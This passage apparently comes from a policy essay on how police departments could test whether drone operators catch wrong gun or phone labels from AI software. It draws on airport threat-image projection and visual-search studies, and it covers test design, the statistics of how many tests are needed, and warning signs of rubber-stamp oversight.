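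Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The effect was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which drone operators seldom do. Small studies also tended to report the largest effects. The effect may therefore be weaker for drone operators than in many laboratory studies.

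Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). That would make the end of a quiet shift a risky time for an operator.

Most of this research concerns people searching images, not checking a machine's labels on live video. But if the software is usually right, its errors are also rare targets, and operators will probably miss some that they would catch in a drill where errors are common.

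### Planted threats at airports

Airports already test screeners during live work by having X-ray machines add pictures of guns or explosives to the images of real passengers' bags. In the United States, screeners who spot too few of these pictures in a month must take extra training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. European rules lead many airports to keep screeners who miss too many off the job until they have retrained and passed a test.

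Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, reported that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of these images judged 34% to be visibly flawed or unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such images may be easier to catch than a weapon somebody has hidden, so 88% may overstate how well screeners find real weapons.

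Planting targets can also make people better at finding them. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two rare letters. Adding trials with known targets raised the share they found from 68.7% to 74.4%. About three quarters of the gain was for the letter the researchers planted often. In another of their experiments, students got no better at finding a letter the researchers never planted. If a department plants only phones labelled as guns, its operators may get no better at noticing a gun the software has missed.

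Chen and Howe (2016) found less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They planted enough targets in simulated scans to raise the share containing one from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Overall, they distinguished scans with targets from those without about as well as pairs of people checking the same scans. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted planted images. But US performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the practice helps screeners find real weapons.

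Testing at American airports has also had problems. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent no results from planted images to the national database. In a separate programme, local staff recruited people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. GAO reported that when a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. Officials suspected that screeners had often known about the local tests, partly because staff struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A police department that lets a supervisor test familiar colleagues is likely to have the same problem.

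### A test procedure for drone desks

A department could start with recordings of calls where someone later established what the person was holding. The operator would hear the original emergency call and watch the video at normal speed, while an examiner played the responding officer on a practice radio channel. Some people in the recordings should have real guns, and some objects should be impossible to identify, so that "I cannot tell" is sometimes the best answer. If the operator has to correct an earlier report, the correction should count only if the examiner hears and acknowledges it before the officers in the recording reach the person.

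The next step is to plant wrong labels in these recordings. The examiner would sometimes make the software label a phone as a gun, and sometimes remove the label from a real gun. These errors should resemble mistakes the software actually makes. HSToday reported that a later GAO review of airport testing found one office had chosen its test scenarios largely by professional judgement instead of assessed risk. Operators could also rate each recording's realism afterwards, as the airport screeners did.

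Wrong labels should be rare, which makes tests slow. If 2% of labels are wrong, an operator must check 1,500 to see 30 wrong ones, which takes more than six hours at 15 seconds each. A drill in which half the labels are wrong covers the same number in 15 minutes but, judging by the radiologists, could make operators look much better than they are. A department could use the short drill for training and spread the longer test over several weeks for measurement.

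Stop commands need to be tested on a real drone. During a practice flight over closed ground, an examiner could make the drone start a wrong action without warning, such as lowering a dummy medical kit in the wrong place. The examiner would record whether the operator noticed, how long the stop command took to arrive and whether the drone stopped. A safety pilot with separate controls would stand by. These measurements would help estimate how likely an operator is to stop a mistake in time.

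Tests should also reproduce the conditions in which operators work. If one person may supervise four drones, some drills should include two calls that become urgent at the same time. Others should take place in the last hour of a night shift, without a break beforehand. An operator who catches 90% of errors in the morning, when rested and watching one screen, may catch far fewer under these conditions.

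### What must stay out of live calls

Nobody should test operators by planting a false label, caller, location or radio message in a live call that armed officers are answering, or by freezing the operator's video during one. In Taylor's experiment, one false sentence about a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man with a phone. Conversely, a false "phone" label on a real gun could make an officer react too late.

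Airports and hospitals can test people during live work because they can cancel the error before it does harm. The airport system displays a message that the threat was a planted image. In the hospital study, the patients were fictitious, and the radiologist learned this when trying to file an abnormal result. But a drone operator may say "gun" on the radio before the examiner can explain that the label was a test.

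When no calls are open, a department could safely test an on-duty operator with one kind of planted error, a proposal to launch a drone to a false alert. The system would block the take-off even if the operator approved it, hide the alert from dispatchers and officers, and cancel the test if a real call came in.

### How many tests are enough

An operator who has missed no errors in a few tests may still miss many in practice. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 30 tests, this chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so an operator who misses nothing in 30 tests could still have a true miss rate of about 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is under 1%, an operator would need about 300 tests without a miss. An operator who missed one would need about 473 tests.

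Few operators are likely to meet that standard, since the airport screeners missed 12% of the planted images. The standard makes more sense for equipment, because staff can send 300 stop commands in a few hours. For people, a department would do better to estimate the miss rate than to hope for zero. If operators miss 36 of 300 wrong labels, the rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 16%. A department needs about 200 tests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 80% at the end of a shift.

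Small departments could pool their results if they used the same recordings, software version and scoring rules. Ten departments that each ran 30 tests would have 300 between them. A state agency or university could keep the recordings secret and run the tests, so departments wouldn't have to rely on local examiners. Every department would have to agree beforehand to report all its results, since those with the worst results might otherwise drop out.

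Pooled tests give less information than the same number of independent tests, because operators in one department share training and habits. If each department runs 30 tests and results within a department have a correlation of 0.05, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.45. The 300 tests then give about as much information as 122 independent ones, and no misses would show only that the average miss rate is below about 2.4%. An average can also hide one bad department. If nine departments miss nothing and the tenth misses 10%, the pooled rate is 1%, so each department also needs to see its own results.

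### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Between tests, supervisors can check the desk's ordinary records for warning signs, such as approvals that come faster than anyone could read the evidence. If a clip lasts four seconds and most approvals come within one second, operators are probably not watching it, unless they had already been studying the same picture. Management may have encouraged this by setting productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues warn can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

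Another sign that operators may be missing errors is that they never refuse a proposal. If 2% of proposals are wrong and operators stop 80% of those, they should refuse at least 16 in every 1,000, and the chance of no refusals in 200 proposals is about 4%. But if the software is wrong only once in 1,000 proposals, 200 approvals in a row would not be unusual.

Supervisors should also count corrections that officers never acknowledge. An officer may have heard the message and been too busy to answer, but the operator cannot know that. If many corrections go unacknowledged, the operator may be catching errors without changing what officers do.

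No police drone programme appears to publish such measures, or the share of wrong proposals that its operators stop. CJTTEC advises departments to choose measures of success before launching a programme, but its examples begin with response times and calls cleared.

Airport authorities keep their results secret partly because an attacker could exploit a known weakness. Police have less reason for secrecy, because most of the people an operator might wrongly describe as armed are not trying to defeat the system. A department could keep its test recordings private and still publish how many errors it planted, how many its operators stopped, how many correct proposals they rejected, and how many corrections reached an officer in time.
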